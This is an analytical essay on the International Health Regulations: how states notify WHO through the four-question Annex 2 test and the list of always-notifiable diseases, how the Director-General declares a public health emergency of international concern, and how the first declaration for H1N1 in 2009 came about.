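# Disease lists, decision rules and Director-General judgment in the International Health Regulations

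## Who reports, who declares and what a declaration does

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are binding rules that require states to report dangerous health events to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, and allow the head of WHO to declare an international emergency. States adopted the rules in their present form in 2005, after the SARS epidemic, and amended them in 2024. For most of that time the IHR had 196 States Parties (the states bound by the rules), and Palestine joined in December 2025. The rules aim to control the international spread of disease without needlessly interfering with travel and trade.

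A state must notify WHO of even a single case of any of four diseases. For other events, national officials answer four questions to decide whether the state must report. WHO's elected Director-General alone judges whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC).

### A closed list and its failure

*A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* traces the present international rules on disease to 1851, when several European states met to agree on measures against cholera. When states set up WHO in 1948, they gave its World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, the power to adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them within a fixed period.

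The Assembly first used this power in 1951 to adopt rules on six diseases (Hardiman, 2012, *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*). By 1969, when the rules got their present name, they covered four: cholera, plague, smallpox and yellow fever. The 1969 text (United Nations Treaty Series, *International Health Regulations*, 1971) looks strict on paper. A national health administration that learned of a first case had 24 hours to notify WHO by telegram or telex, and another 24 hours to name the infected area. During an epidemic, it had to report the number of cases and deaths to WHO at least once a week. In 1981, with smallpox eradicated, the Assembly removed it from the list, leaving three diseases.

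The rules' second weakness, besides the short list, was that nearly everything depended on the government with the outbreak. Baker and Fidler (2006), in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, write that WHO could use only the information that states provided. The wording was slightly looser, since under Article 11 WHO was to pass on findings from its own surveillance programme "when appropriate". But WHO could investigate an outbreak only if the disease was on the list and the government consented. Baker and Fidler note that governments' fear of losing trade and travel undermined the duty to report. They judge that the 1969 rules had lost their effectiveness by the mid-1990s at the latest. The Assembly seems to have agreed, since it asked for a revision in 1995.

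The revision had been under way for eight years when SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) arrived. According to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, the disease emerged in southern China in November 2002 and spread along international air routes in early 2003. By GAO's count, it had infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and killed more than 800 by 11 July 2003. Chinese officials did not cooperate at first, and GAO found that this delayed WHO's response.

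China's silence about SARS, though, did not clearly break any article of the 1969 rules. The duty to notify WHO within 24 hours and WHO's weak power to investigate covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so neither applied to SARS. A longer list would not have helped, because nobody can list a disease that doctors have not yet seen. SARS discredited the closed list by showing that it failed for the kind of event in which an international alarm matters most, a new infection that spreads fast and that nobody yet knows how to treat.

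The Assembly adopted the revised rules on 23 May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They still contain a short list of diseases but now rely mainly on a general idea of a dangerous event. They define "disease" as any illness or medical condition that could seriously harm people, whatever its origin or source. Baker and Fidler read this as covering noncommunicable as well as communicable disease, and accidents and deliberate releases as well as natural outbreaks.

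### The state's part: notifying and answering

The IHR separate three decisions that people often confuse. A state decides whether to notify WHO of an event. The Director-General decides whether a PHEIC exists, and then what to recommend to states. Each decision has its own test and legal force.

Article 6 requires a state to assess events in its territory with the four-question decision instrument in Annex 2. National officials have 48 hours to assess an event and, if it qualifies, 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. This duty is binding and continues after the first notification. The state must also give WHO laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and an account of the measures it has taken.

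A notification does not mean that an emergency exists. The duty to notify deliberately covers every event that "may constitute" a PHEIC, and Baker and Fidler expected from the outset that WHO would not declare most notified events to be PHEICs. A government therefore admits no wrongdoing by notifying, and Article 11 gives it some protection. WHO may not make the information generally available to other states until one of several conditions holds, for instance that the Director-General has declared a PHEIC or that WHO has confirmed international spread. Under Article 8, officials who know too little to complete the test should still consult WHO. The marked-up text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) shows that the 2024 amendments changed "may" to "should" in this provision.

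Articles 9 and 10 cover events that a government has not reported. WHO may now take account of reports from other sources, which can include other international organizations, charities, doctors and the press. WHO assesses the report on epidemiological principles and takes it to the state where the event is supposedly happening. It must try to obtain verification from that state before acting on the report. The state has 24 hours to send a first reply or acknowledgement, together with whatever public health information is available. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state declines, WHO should share what it knows with other states when the size of the risk justifies it; before 2024, the wording here too was only "may". A state that finds evidence of a risk abroad, such as a sick traveller who has brought an infection in, must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable.

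This made it harder for a government to hide an outbreak. Staying silent could work under the 1969 rules, but now WHO may already have heard from a neighbour or a hospital, and the government has to answer a direct question by a deadline. Baker and Fidler saw this as a way for WHO to avoid being blocked by governments that fail to report, and perhaps to hear sooner about outbreaks in countries whose surveillance is slow. WHO can still only ask, since neither article lets it send a team into a country that refuses one.

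### What counts as a PHEIC

Article 1 defines a PHEIC as "an extraordinary event" that, as the Director-General determines by the procedure in the Regulations, meets two further conditions. It must put public health in other countries at risk because disease could spread across borders, and it must "potentially require a coordinated international response".

The Regulations do not define "extraordinary" or tie it to a number of cases or deaths. They do define "event", which covers both outbreaks of disease and occurrences that only create a potential for disease, so a laboratory leak could in principle count as an event before anyone fell ill.

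The condition about other states requires only a risk of international spread, so an outbreak can meet it while every known patient is still in one country. An epidemic with no real prospect of crossing a border does not meet it, however many people it kills at home.

An event need only "potentially" require a coordinated international response, so the Director-General has to find only that countries might need to act together. *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), an analysis on the international-law blog Völkerrechtsblog, describes this threshold as deliberately broad, to help WHO keep an overview of emerging threats and to get states to report early.

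The definition leaves much to judgment. Two careful people could read the same outbreak data and disagree about whether the event is extraordinary, and the text would not settle the disagreement. The definition is also partly circular, because an event becomes a PHEIC in law only when the Director-General determines that it is one. An outbreak may therefore fit the definition for months without having any special legal status.

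### Article 12, step by step

If the Director-General takes the preliminary view, based on an assessment under the Regulations, that a PHEIC is occurring, Article 12 requires the Director-General to consult the state or states where the event is taking place.

If the Director-General and the affected state agree that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General seeks the views of an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts convened for that event, on suitable temporary recommendations. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the question goes through the Article 49 procedure, in which the committee gives its views on whether a PHEIC exists, the affected state can argue its case, and the Director-General makes the final determination. The affected state therefore has a right to be consulted and heard, and can delay the process by up to two days by disagreeing, but it cannot veto the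 determination.

In making the determination the Director-General must consider five matters:

- information from the affected state or states;
- the decision instrument in Annex 2;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee;
- scientific principles, the available evidence and other relevant information;
- an assessment of the risk to human health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic.

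The Regulations do not weight or rank these considerations. The Annex 2 test, which can oblige a state to notify WHO, is only one of them, and no combination of answers to it automatically produces a PHEIC.

The last item is odd because the Director-General has to assess the risk of interference with traffic, although the definition of a PHEIC doesn't mention it. It is also unclear whether this risk should count for or against declaring. Disruption of travel and trade could be a reason to declare, because states would then need a common approach, or a reason not to, if the declaration itself is likely to make governments close their borders.

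The article is also unclear about when the committee should be consulted. If the Director-General and the affected state agree that a PHEIC exists, the next step is to ask the committee about recommendations, which suggests that the PHEIC has already been determined. But the committee's advice is also listed among the things to consider before deciding whether a PHEIC exists. For years this tension had no practical consequence, because Directors-General convened a committee first. In May 2026 the Director-General declared an outbreak of Ebola caused by the Bundibugyo virus a PHEIC before any committee had met, which was a first according to Völkerrechtsblog.

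Under the 2024 amendments, a Director-General who determines that an event is a PHEIC must also determine whether it is a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alarm. The amended text has applied to most parties since 19 September 2025. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, and those states remain under the older wording for as long as their rejections stand.

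### The Emergency Committee

The Director-General forms a committee only when an event calls for one, picking its members from a roster of experts that the Director-General keeps and from WHO's other advisory panels. Each State Party can have one expert added to the roster. Members should be chosen for the expertise the event demands, with regard to fair geographical representation, and at least one should be an expert nominated by the affected state. The Director-General can also appoint technical advisers to assist the committee.

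Under Article 48 the committee can give its views, at the Director-General's request, on whether an event is a PHEIC, whether a PHEIC should end, and on temporary recommendations. Article 49 sets out how it works. The Director-General supplies the agenda, the information and any proposed recommendations. The members elect a chairperson, often meet by telephone or video, and write a brief summary report after each meeting. The affected state presents its views but cannot ask for a postponement to do so.

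Articles 48 and 49 set no voting rule for the Emergency Committee and give its members no right to record dissent, so the Regulations do not settle how a Director-General should interpret a split among them. By contrast, the Review Committee, a separate IHR body that advises on amendments and on how the Regulations work, decides by majority, and members who disagree have the right to include their dissent in its report.

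The committee's advice is not legally binding. Its views go to the Director-General "for consideration", and the Director-General makes the final determination. The same official also chooses the advisers, sets their agenda and proposes the measures. Publicity is the main restraint on this power. The Director-General must send all States Parties the determination together with the committee's membership and views, and must afterwards make the information public. The governments that fund WHO and elect its head can therefore see when a Director-General overrules a committee.

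Ending a PHEIC follows much the same process. The Director-General consults the affected states, takes the committee's views and decides. An affected state may propose ending the emergency and may put its case to the committee. The 2024 amendments, as set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), added the test that an emergency has ended when it "no longer meets the relevant definition". The Annex 2 instrument, which officials use to spot new events, is not used at this stage. A PHEIC has no expiry date and lasts until the Director-General declares it over.

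### What a declaration changes, and what it leaves alone

The most direct legal consequence of a PHEIC is that the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. These can address the affected states or all the others, and can cover travellers, baggage, cargo, ships and aircraft. They range from advice that no special measures are needed, through exit screening and contact tracing, to refusal of entry. The Director-General must avoid measures that restrict traffic or intrude on people more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect health equally well.

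Unlike the PHEIC itself, the recommendations expire automatically after three months unless the Director-General extends them, by up to three months at a time. They cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly meets once a year, so they can last at most about two years. The Director-General can also issue new recommendations after an emergency has ended, to prevent a recurrence or detect it early.

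A declaration also changes what WHO can and must do. It lifts the restriction on sharing what a state has notified, and it allows WHO to offer the affected state further help, including an assessment of how severe the international risk is and whether control measures are adequate. Since the 2024 amendments, WHO must also work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products during a PHEIC. States' own duties here are much weaker. They undertake to support the response "subject to applicable law and available resources", which leaves them ample room to limit their support on budgetary grounds.

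WHO cannot give states orders, even after the Director-General declares an emergency. Article 1 defines a temporary recommendation as "non-binding advice", so a state does not breach an obligation merely by ignoring one. The Director-General also cannot close a border, reopen one or impose a penalty. The IHR are therefore more binding at the start of the process than after a declaration. A government must notify WHO of a suspicious cluster of cases within 24 hours of assessing it, but once that cluster has become a declared international emergency, the government can treat WHO's temporary recommendations as advice.

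Article 43 places the one real constraint on states. A government may go further than WHO recommends, but its measures must rest on scientific principles and the available evidence, and must not restrict traffic more than reasonable alternatives would. If a measure interferes significantly with traffic, which generally means refusing entry or departure to people or goods or delaying them for more than 24 hours, the government must inform WHO within 48 hours and give its health reasons. It need not do so if a recommendation already covers the measure. This gives the recommendations a modest legal function despite their name, since states that follow them do not have to justify their measures. WHO "may request" that a state reconsider a measure, and the state must review it within three months, taking WHO's advice into account. Völkerrechtsblog describes states as bound to revise or remove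 measures that WHO finds unjustified, but the text does not require this. Another state that suffers from the measure can ask for consultations. Arbitration is compulsory only between states that have accepted it in advance.

This can do little to restrain a determined government. Within days of the Bundibugyo declaration in 2026, Völkerrechtsblog reports, the United States barred entry to travellers from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and South Sudan, and Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for ninety days. The blog argues that such blanket measures are hard to reconcile with Article 43. The argument is strong where a ban is based on nationality instead of exposure to the virus, but no body within the IHR could strike the bans down.

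A declaration can carry weight in domestic law that the IHR do not give it. Research on the COVID-19 pandemic, which Völkerrechtsblog summarizes, found that governments routinely cited the PHEIC in emergency decrees and used it to justify restrictions, and that national courts considered it when judging whether those restrictions were lawful.

That influence can also discourage reporting. The 2005 rules rest on something like a bargain, in which states report outbreaks early and other states refrain from punishing them for it. If a declaration leads governments to shut out travellers from the affected country, the next health minister who sees an unusual cluster of cases has a reason to wait a few days before telling WHO. WHO can question that minister and pass on what it has learned from others, but it cannot promise that neighbouring countries will keep their borders open.

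## The four always-reported diseases and the four-question test

Annex 2 of the IHR, the decision instrument for notification, is a flow chart followed by guiding questions. Every event that a country's surveillance system detects enters the chart through one of three boxes at the top.

### Three ways into the chart

Four diseases are always notifiable: smallpox, polio caused by wild-type poliovirus, human influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. Officials must notify WHO of even a single case, without applying the four-question test. WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events* (2008) gives the reason that a case of any of the four is "unusual or unexpected and may have serious public health impact". Those are also two of the test's four criteria, and two "yes" answers are enough to make an event notifiable, so a case of any of these diseases already meets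 the test's threshold.

A longer list names diseases that officials must always assess but need not always notify. These are cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (Ebola, Lassa, Marburg) and other diseases of special national or regional concern, such as dengue, Rift Valley fever and meningococcal disease. WHO lists them because they have proved able to cause serious harm and spread quickly between countries. Many are also routine somewhere. A country that has cholera every rainy season would flood WHO with reports if it had to notify each case, so officials use the test to pick out the outbreaks that matter to other countries.

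Formally, a single case of Ebola does not automatically require notification, although it is hard to imagine one that would fail the test. Even specialists confuse the two lists. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012), which WHO commissioned, describes cholera, plague, yellow fever and the haemorrhagic fevers as notifiable in all circumstances.

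The remaining box covers any other event of potential international concern, including events of unknown cause or source. It includes chemical spills and radiation as well as infections, and SARS would have fallen under it in 2002. Events in this box go through the same four questions as those on the assessment list, so the list makes only a modest difference. It stops officials from dismissing an outbreak of cholera or Lassa fever before they have answered any of the questions.

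The 2024 amendments changed little of this. In the marked-up text that the European Commission published, both lists contain the same diseases as in 2005, and neither includes COVID-19. The only substantive addition is in the box for other events, which now mentions "clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause", the form in which COVID-19 first appeared. Such clusters already belonged there as events of unknown cause. The new wording may make officials less likely to overlook one, but they must still answer the four questions and can still answer "no".

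### Why these four diseases

WHO's text gives a single reason for all four diseases, but the case for each is fairly easy to reconstruct.

Smallpox no longer circulates, so a new case would point to a laboratory accident or a deliberate release. Polio was close to eradication when governments negotiated the rules. Most people who catch the virus never fall ill, so one paralysed child can be the only visible sign of hundreds of infections. The list covers only "wild-type" polio, which excludes cases that come from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine. SARS had disappeared from people by 2005, so its return would mean it had crossed over from animals again or escaped from a laboratory.

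Three of the four entries are known diseases whose reappearance is alarming because they should be absent. The fourth, influenza caused by a new subtype, is a category, so it can cover a virus that did not exist when governments wrote the list. A new subtype has not been circulating among people, so few are likely to be immune, and influenza spreads fast. Applying this entry requires a laboratory that can tell one subtype from another.

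A laboratory can usually determine whether a patient has one of the four diseases, so officials do not have to forecast anything. A footnote to the chart makes WHO's case definitions the standard.

### How a list got back into the rules

WHO had wanted to do without a disease list. Its *Work sheet on the International Health Regulations revision proposals* (2003) proposed replacing the duty to report cholera, plague and yellow fever with a duty to report emergencies of international concern, whatever the disease. The work sheet acknowledged that this would be a major change for surveillance systems, most of which relied on clinical or laboratory diagnosis. An undated early version of the flow chart, WHO's *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, has the four questions and twelve indicators to help answer them, but names no diseases.

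Many governments objected to the omission. WHO held regional consultations between March and July 2004, and 39 member states also sent written comments. According to WHO's *Summary report of regional consultations* (2004), states generally accepted the test, but many wanted a list of specific diseases as well, though they disagreed about whether it should be binding or only a guide. One suggestion was for a special committee to choose the diseases and update the list from time to time. Other states were content with the test alone. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Regional Consultation on the Revised International Health Regulations* (2004) records that African delegates, who met in Harare in June, asked for both a disease list and the general concept of an emergency.

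A binding list is easy to apply, even for a health ministry with few epidemiologists, because a diagnosis is enough to establish the duty to report. Unlike a list that only guides, it also prevents a government from deciding that a case is not worth reporting. But officials might treat any list as complete, which was how the 1969 rules had failed.

WHO's Secretariat answered with a draft that had two lists, which the chair of the negotiations reproduced unchanged in January 2005 in WHO's *Review and approval of proposed amendments to the International Health Regulations*. The binding list included only smallpox, SARS, and polio in an area from which it had already been eradicated, and it omitted influenza. A separate "Part B" named nine diseases that officials always had to assess, including inhalational anthrax, Nipah virus infection and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever.

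The chair had left the annex alone because experts nominated by states from every WHO region were about to examine it. They met in Geneva on 17 and 18 February 2005 under Preben Aavitsland of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. Their report, WHO's *Instrumento de decisión para la evaluación y notificación de eventos* (2005), gave the annex the layout it still has, with both lists and the box for other events at the top of one chart. The experts abolished Part B, dropped the names of anthrax, Nipah and Crimean-Congo fever, and added the open category of diseases of national or regional concern. They also removed the geographical condition on polio and added a fourth always-notifiable disease, influenza "with pandemic potential", leaving WHO to define the phrase.

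By the time the World Health Assembly adopted the rules in May, that phrase had become "human influenza caused by a new subtype". The new wording was harder to dispute, because a laboratory can identify a subtype. Pandemic potential is a forecast, and a government with a poultry industry to protect could dispute it for weeks. The adopted text also says only that a case of any of the four diseases "may" have a serious public health impact, whereas the experts had written that every case does.

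The experts also wanted WHO to review the instrument, particularly its diseases, every two or three years. Almost two decades later, governments amended the Regulations after a pandemic and kept the same diseases. The 2005 compromise gave supporters of a binding list four diseases that must always be reported, gave supporters of a guiding list a longer list, and left everything else to the four-question test.

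### Two "yes" answers out of four

The test consists of these questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A state must notify the event if the answer to at least two of the four questions is "yes". Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen patterns of answers. One has no "yes" and four have exactly one, so the other eleven require notification. The table groups them by the answers to the first two questions.

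| Serious? | Unusual or unexpected? | What else makes the event notifiable | Notifiable patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | nothing | 4 of 4 |
| yes | no | "yes" on spread or on restrictions | 3 of 4 |
| no | yes | "yes" on spread or on restrictions | 3 of 4 |
| no | no | "yes" on both spread and restrictions | 1 of 4 |

The flow chart lays out this rule in six boxes. Officials first decide whether the event is serious. The question about unusualness follows in two separate boxes, one for each answer. If the event is both serious and unusual, officials notify it without answering further questions. The question about spread also appears twice, and the question about restrictions appears once, at the end.

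The pattern no, no, yes, yes is easy to get wrong in a chart like this. Under the written rule, an event that is neither serious nor unusual is still notifiable if the answer to both remaining questions is "yes", but officials may think they are done after the first two. An example might be a mild, familiar stomach infection that investigators trace to exported shellfish.

The second box about spread only makes sense as a provision for this pattern. If the path ended after two "no" answers, everyone still on it would have exactly one "yes", and one box about spread would be enough. The second box allows officials who have no "yes" so far to go on to the question about restrictions if they find a risk of spread, and to stop if they do not. Read this way, the chart agrees with the rule in all sixteen patterns, which would be impossible with fewer than six boxes. Officials who find the arrows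 confusing can use the sentence at the end of the annex, which requires notification when an event meets any two of the criteria.

The questions are broader than they look. The guidance in Annex 2 divides them into eleven smaller ones, and a single "yes" to a smaller question makes the answer to the main question "yes". In the experts' text of February 2005, which the adopted annex follows closely, an event counts as serious in any of three situations:

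- cases or deaths are numerous for the place and time;
- the event could have a high impact, for instance because health workers are among the sick or the area is densely populated;
- the country needs outside help to investigate or control it.

An event carries a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions if similar events have led to them before, if the suspected source is a product that has crossed a border, or if the event is connected with an international gathering or a busy tourist area. A request for more information from foreign officials or the international media is also enough. A small outbreak in a poor country could therefore become notifiable because the health ministry needs help from a foreign laboratory and a foreign reporter has asked about the outbreak.

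The question about restrictions is also odd because it concerns how other governments are likely to behave, which may have little to do with how dangerous the disease is. It still makes sense in rules meant to limit needless interference with trade, since WHO can hardly calm an overreaction to an event it has not been told about.

### The test at work: the MV Hondius

In 2026 a cluster of hantavirus infections occurred aboard the cruise ship MV Hondius. People usually catch hantaviruses on land, by breathing in dust from rodent droppings or urine. Hantavirus disease is not one of the four always-notifiable diseases. Officials could disagree about whether it belongs on the assessment list, because some hantaviruses cause a haemorrhagic fever but the list gives only Ebola, Lassa and Marburg as examples. They would have to answer the same four questions either way, because the box for other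 events also leads to them.

The answer to the question about seriousness is clearly "yes". Some hantaviruses kill a large share of the people who fall ill, and the annex lists high fatality as an example of a potentially high impact. A ship's infirmary also cannot investigate such a cluster or treat severe cases for long, so the need for outside help would be enough by itself for a "yes".

The event was also unusual. Under Annex 2, an event is unusual if it is out of the ordinary for the area, season or population, and doctors do not expect a disease of rodents among cruise passengers at sea.

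The risk of international spread is harder to judge. Officials who take "spread" to mean a chain of infections would want to know which hantavirus they were dealing with, because most do not pass from person to person, though the Andes virus of South America can. But the guidance in Annex 2 also covers an infected person crossing a border, and cruise ship passengers go home to different countries. Under that wording, the answer is "yes" even if no passenger infects anyone else.

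Restrictions were also a real possibility, because a port can turn away a ship with a dangerous infection on board, and international tourism is one of the circumstances the annex lists.

The first two answers alone therefore made the cluster notifiable, without a final count of cases or agreement on how the virus was spreading. Who had to notify is less obvious, because Article 6 places the duty on the state in whose territory an event occurs, and that test is hard to apply to a ship between ports. The separate duty to report imported cases fills part of the gap.

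### How consistently officials answer

The Hondius is an easy case. Researchers have studied in several ways how the test performs on harder ones, and they describe the results with two terms from medical screening. Sensitivity is the share of events that deserve notification that the test catches, and specificity is the share of other events that it correctly leaves out. Baker and Fidler argue that the Regulations imply a sensitivity of 100 percent, because states must report every event that meets the requirements.

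The most direct study is *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, 2011). The researchers sent ten short descriptions of invented events to 193 National IHR Focal Points, the offices through which governments communicate with WHO. Between November 2009 and January 2010, 142 of them (74 percent) replied. For each event, the officials answered the four questions, said whether the IHR required notification, and gave their personal opinion on whether WHO should hear of it. Seven public health experts answered the same questions separately, and the researchers accepted an answer as correct if at least five of them gave it.

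Officials did well on the events that deserved notification. The panel considered five of the ten events notifiable, and between 76 and 91 percent of officials agreed on each. The median official correctly identified four of the five.

The officials did much worse on the four events that the panel considered not notifiable. Agreement with the panel ranged from 42 to 60 percent, about what guessing would produce, and the median official classified only two of the four correctly. The panel could not agree on the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in animals, but 78 percent of the officials would have notified it.

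Officials disagreed on all four questions, but most often on the one about international spread. In ten cases, fewer than 60 percent of officials agreed on an answer to a question, and five of those cases concerned spread. One of the five involved an unexplained pneumonia that had killed health workers, much like the start of SARS. Haustein and colleagues suggest that officials disagreed about spread because the guidance in Annex 2 gives more weight to circumstances, such as a patient's recent travel, than to how contagious the disease is. Some officials may therefore have considered whether spread was imminent, and others whether the virus could spread eventually.

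Officials also disagreed about how large an increase in dengue counts as serious, and whether a bacterium that resists every antibiotic is still unexpected after years of warnings from doctors. Their answers about travel and trade restrictions varied for some events too, perhaps because those answers require guessing about politics.

Officials also broke the two-of-four rule. The experts always followed it, but 64 percent of the focal points departed from it at least once. Focal points did so in 15 percent of all their assessments, usually, it seems, by answering "yes" to two questions and then deciding that the event was not notifiable. These departures seem to have made the results slightly better. If officials had applied the rule strictly, they would have correctly left out only one of the panel's four non-notifiable events instead of two, and would not have caught significantly more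 of the events that deserved notification.

The panel is a weaker standard than the word "correct" suggests. It could not reach a five-vote majority on a quarter of the individual questions. At least three of its members, including Aavitsland, had also belonged to the group that redesigned the annex in February 2005, so the study partly measures whether officials read the test as its designers did. WHO paid for the research, and two of its employees co-wrote it. Ten events is also a very small sample for calculating a percentage.

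Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used a larger sample of real events, 175 past appearances of new, resurgent or drug-resistant infections. One investigator applied the four questions strictly to each event, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts, who did not see the investigator's answers, then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern.

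The experts considered 46 of the 175 events to be of international concern. The test would have required notification of 44 of them, a sensitivity of about 96 percent. It would also have required notification of 80 of the other 129, so its specificity was 38 percent. Nearly two of every three notifications would have concerned an event that the experts did not consider to be of international concern.

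The questions answered least accurately in this study were different from the ones that had divided the officials. The investigator's answer matched the experts' later view only half the time on seriousness and 58 percent of the time on unusualness, compared with 81 percent on spread and 96 percent on restrictions. But Haustein and colleagues tested whether many officials would give the same answer, while Edelstein and colleagues tested whether one person's answer would prove right. Officials can disagree on a question that a careful investigator usually gets right. The figure for restrictions may also be high partly because restrictions are rare, which makes "no" a safe guess.

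Both groups of researchers accept the false alarms, and their reasoning is sound as long as states send few notifications. WHO can review and set aside an unnecessary notification, whereas an outbreak it never hears about can cross several borders. If states began to apply the test strictly to everything, sorting the notifications would take more work. Edelstein and colleagues would then tighten the definitions of "serious" and "unusual". But the vagueness of those words allows the test to cover threats that nobody foresaw in 2005, so tighter definitions could miss some of them.

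Officials rate the test highly. Between October 2009 and February 2010, Anema and colleagues interviewed 29 focal points and then surveyed all focal points, receiving 133 replies. Of those who answered, 95 percent called Annex 2 always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify, 88 percent rated their own knowledge of it as good or excellent, and 77 percent said they always or usually used it for potential emergencies. These are self-reports, and they fit poorly with the uneven answers that Haustein and colleagues collected in the same months. Most officials also had little practice. In the study of invented events, 18 percent had not applied Annex 2 in the past year and another 51 percent had applied it less than once a month. Those who used it more often agreed with the expert panel more often, although frequency of use and national income together explained only 15 percent of the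 differences between countries.

Half of the respondents to the survey by Anema and colleagues wanted WHO to supply numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Thresholds would help with dengue, where the dispute is about how many cases are too many, but not with a new disease, because no one can set a threshold for it in advance.

The survey also found that almost 95 percent of the offices had access to data on new subtypes of influenza, but only 39 percent received data on chemical contamination and 29 percent on radioactive spills, although the IHR cover all three. The test is designed for any hazard, but focal points cannot apply it to a chemical leak if the environment ministry never tells them about it. The problem persisted ten years later. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, which drew 121 responses from the 196 States Parties in late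 2019, found that most focal points knew how to notify WHO, but they reported limited access to important ministries in their own governments, or a lack of cooperation from them.

### The state answers for itself

All of these studies asked people to judge events when nothing was at stake for their country. Haustein and colleagues point out that the results show what officials think a state should notify, which may differ from what a government does. They cite a WHO audit which found that focal points were not yet a major source of early information on real events. Because the same offices recognized notifiable events well enough in the exercise, the researchers doubted that the wording of Annex 2 was to blame. They looked for the cause in weak surveillance, poor communication within governments, politics and money.

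The survey by Anema and colleagues gives some idea of the political side of notification. Forty percent of focal points needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO. Asked what worried them about contacting WHO early, 28 percent mentioned unnecessary media attention, 25 percent alarm in their own government, and 18 percent needless restrictions on trade or travel. The most common worry about telling a neighbouring country early, mentioned by 31 percent, was alarming its government. But more than 40 percent had none of the listed worries. The survey was voluntary, and a government determined to hide outbreaks is unlikely to have said so in a questionnaire for WHO.

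A government that does not want to report an outbreak can usually avoid doing so without lying. It can judge that the outbreak is not yet serious, that it is normal for the season, and that the risk of spread is not significant, and nobody outside the government has to approve these answers. If a panel of seven experts cannot agree on a quarter of such questions, WHO will struggle to show that a particular "no" was dishonest. Governments have less discretion over the four always-reported diseases, because they must report any confirmed case. But someone must first confirm the case, and a ministry can be slow to send a sample to the laboratory.

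Governments also kept control over when the notification deadline starts. The chair's draft of January 2005 would have required notification within 24 or 48 hours of receiving information about an event, but under the adopted text the 24 hours start only after the assessment. The 48-hour limit on assessment is in another annex, among the capacities that states must develop, and it covers only reports of urgent events. During the talks on the 2024 amendments, India, Malaysia, New Zealand, Russia and the United States each proposed adding a 48-hour limit to the duty to notify itself, according to a WHO compilation (2023), but the adopted amendments left it out.

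Clearer questions or a tighter deadline would help officials who want to report but are unsure whether they must. They would do little to persuade a minister who expects a notification to devastate tourism and halt meat exports. Several states raised this problem in the 2004 consultations and suggested that WHO and other institutions look for ways to compensate countries that suffered economically for being open about an outbreak. The Regulations that governments adopted the following year contain no such compensation.

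## Influenza H1N1, 2009: a declaration attacked as a false alarm

Margaret Chan, then WHO's Director-General, declared the first PHEIC on 25 April 2009, less than two years after the revised IHR took effect. A new H1N1 influenza virus, which newspapers called swine flu because it descended from pig viruses, was spreading in Mexico and the United States. On 11 June she announced that an influenza pandemic had begun. This second announcement, which drew most of the later criticism, came under a separate system, the six-phase scale in WHO's influenza planning guidance.

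### How the first PHEIC came about

The fullest account of these weeks is in WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), the report of an IHR Review Committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg. In early April, WHO's regional office for the Americas noticed press reports of a respiratory outbreak in La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people in Mexico, where officials had counted 444 cases by 6 April. The office asked Mexico's National IHR Focal Point to verify the reports. The focal point confirmed the outbreak, applied the four questions in Annex 2, and told WHO that the outbreak might constitute a PHEIC. Mexico could not have used the list of always-notifiable diseases to identify the event, because no laboratory had yet identified the virus.

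In mid-April, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found an unknown influenza virus in two children in southern California. On 23 April, laboratories in Canada and the United States matched it to samples from Mexico. American officials reported it to WHO as a new subtype, which would put it on the always-notifiable list. That classification required some interpretation, even though the list entry was supposed to need only a laboratory result. Virologists name influenza subtypes after two proteins on the virus's surface, and another H1N1 virus was already causing seasonal influenza in people. However, the new virus had a different ancestry, and vaccination against the seasonal one gave no protection against it.

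By 24 April, the United States had confirmed seven cases. Mexico had nearly 1,000 cases, most of them unconfirmed, and 59 deaths. The Emergency Committee met by telephone the next day and agreed that the event was a PHEIC. Chan declared one and asked all countries to watch more closely for unusual influenza-like illness and severe pneumonia.

The committee also advised her to leave the influenza pandemic alert at phase 3 until it knew more about the virus. Many health officials had expected a move to phase 4 that day, according to CIDRAP's *WHO declares public health emergency as US swine flu cases rise* (2009), a University of Minnesota news service report. So from the start, an international emergency was in force under the IHR while the pandemic alert remained at phase 3.

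### What the phases measured

The phases had no basis in the IHR. WHO had used them since 1999 to help governments plan for a pandemic, and it posted a revised version on its website on 25 April 2009, the day of the first declaration. The upper phases had these criteria:

- Phase 4: a new virus from animals spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in the community.
- Phase 5: the virus has caused sustained community outbreaks in at least two countries in one of WHO's six regions.
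- Phase 6: it has also done so in at least one country in another region.

None of these criteria concerns how ill people become, so a mild virus that spread widely could have reached phase 6, while one that killed half its victims but spread poorly would have stayed at a lower phase. The dates show that the phase changed independently of the PHEIC.

| Date | PHEIC under the IHR | Influenza phase |
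|---|---|---|
| 25 April 2009 | declared | stays at 3 |
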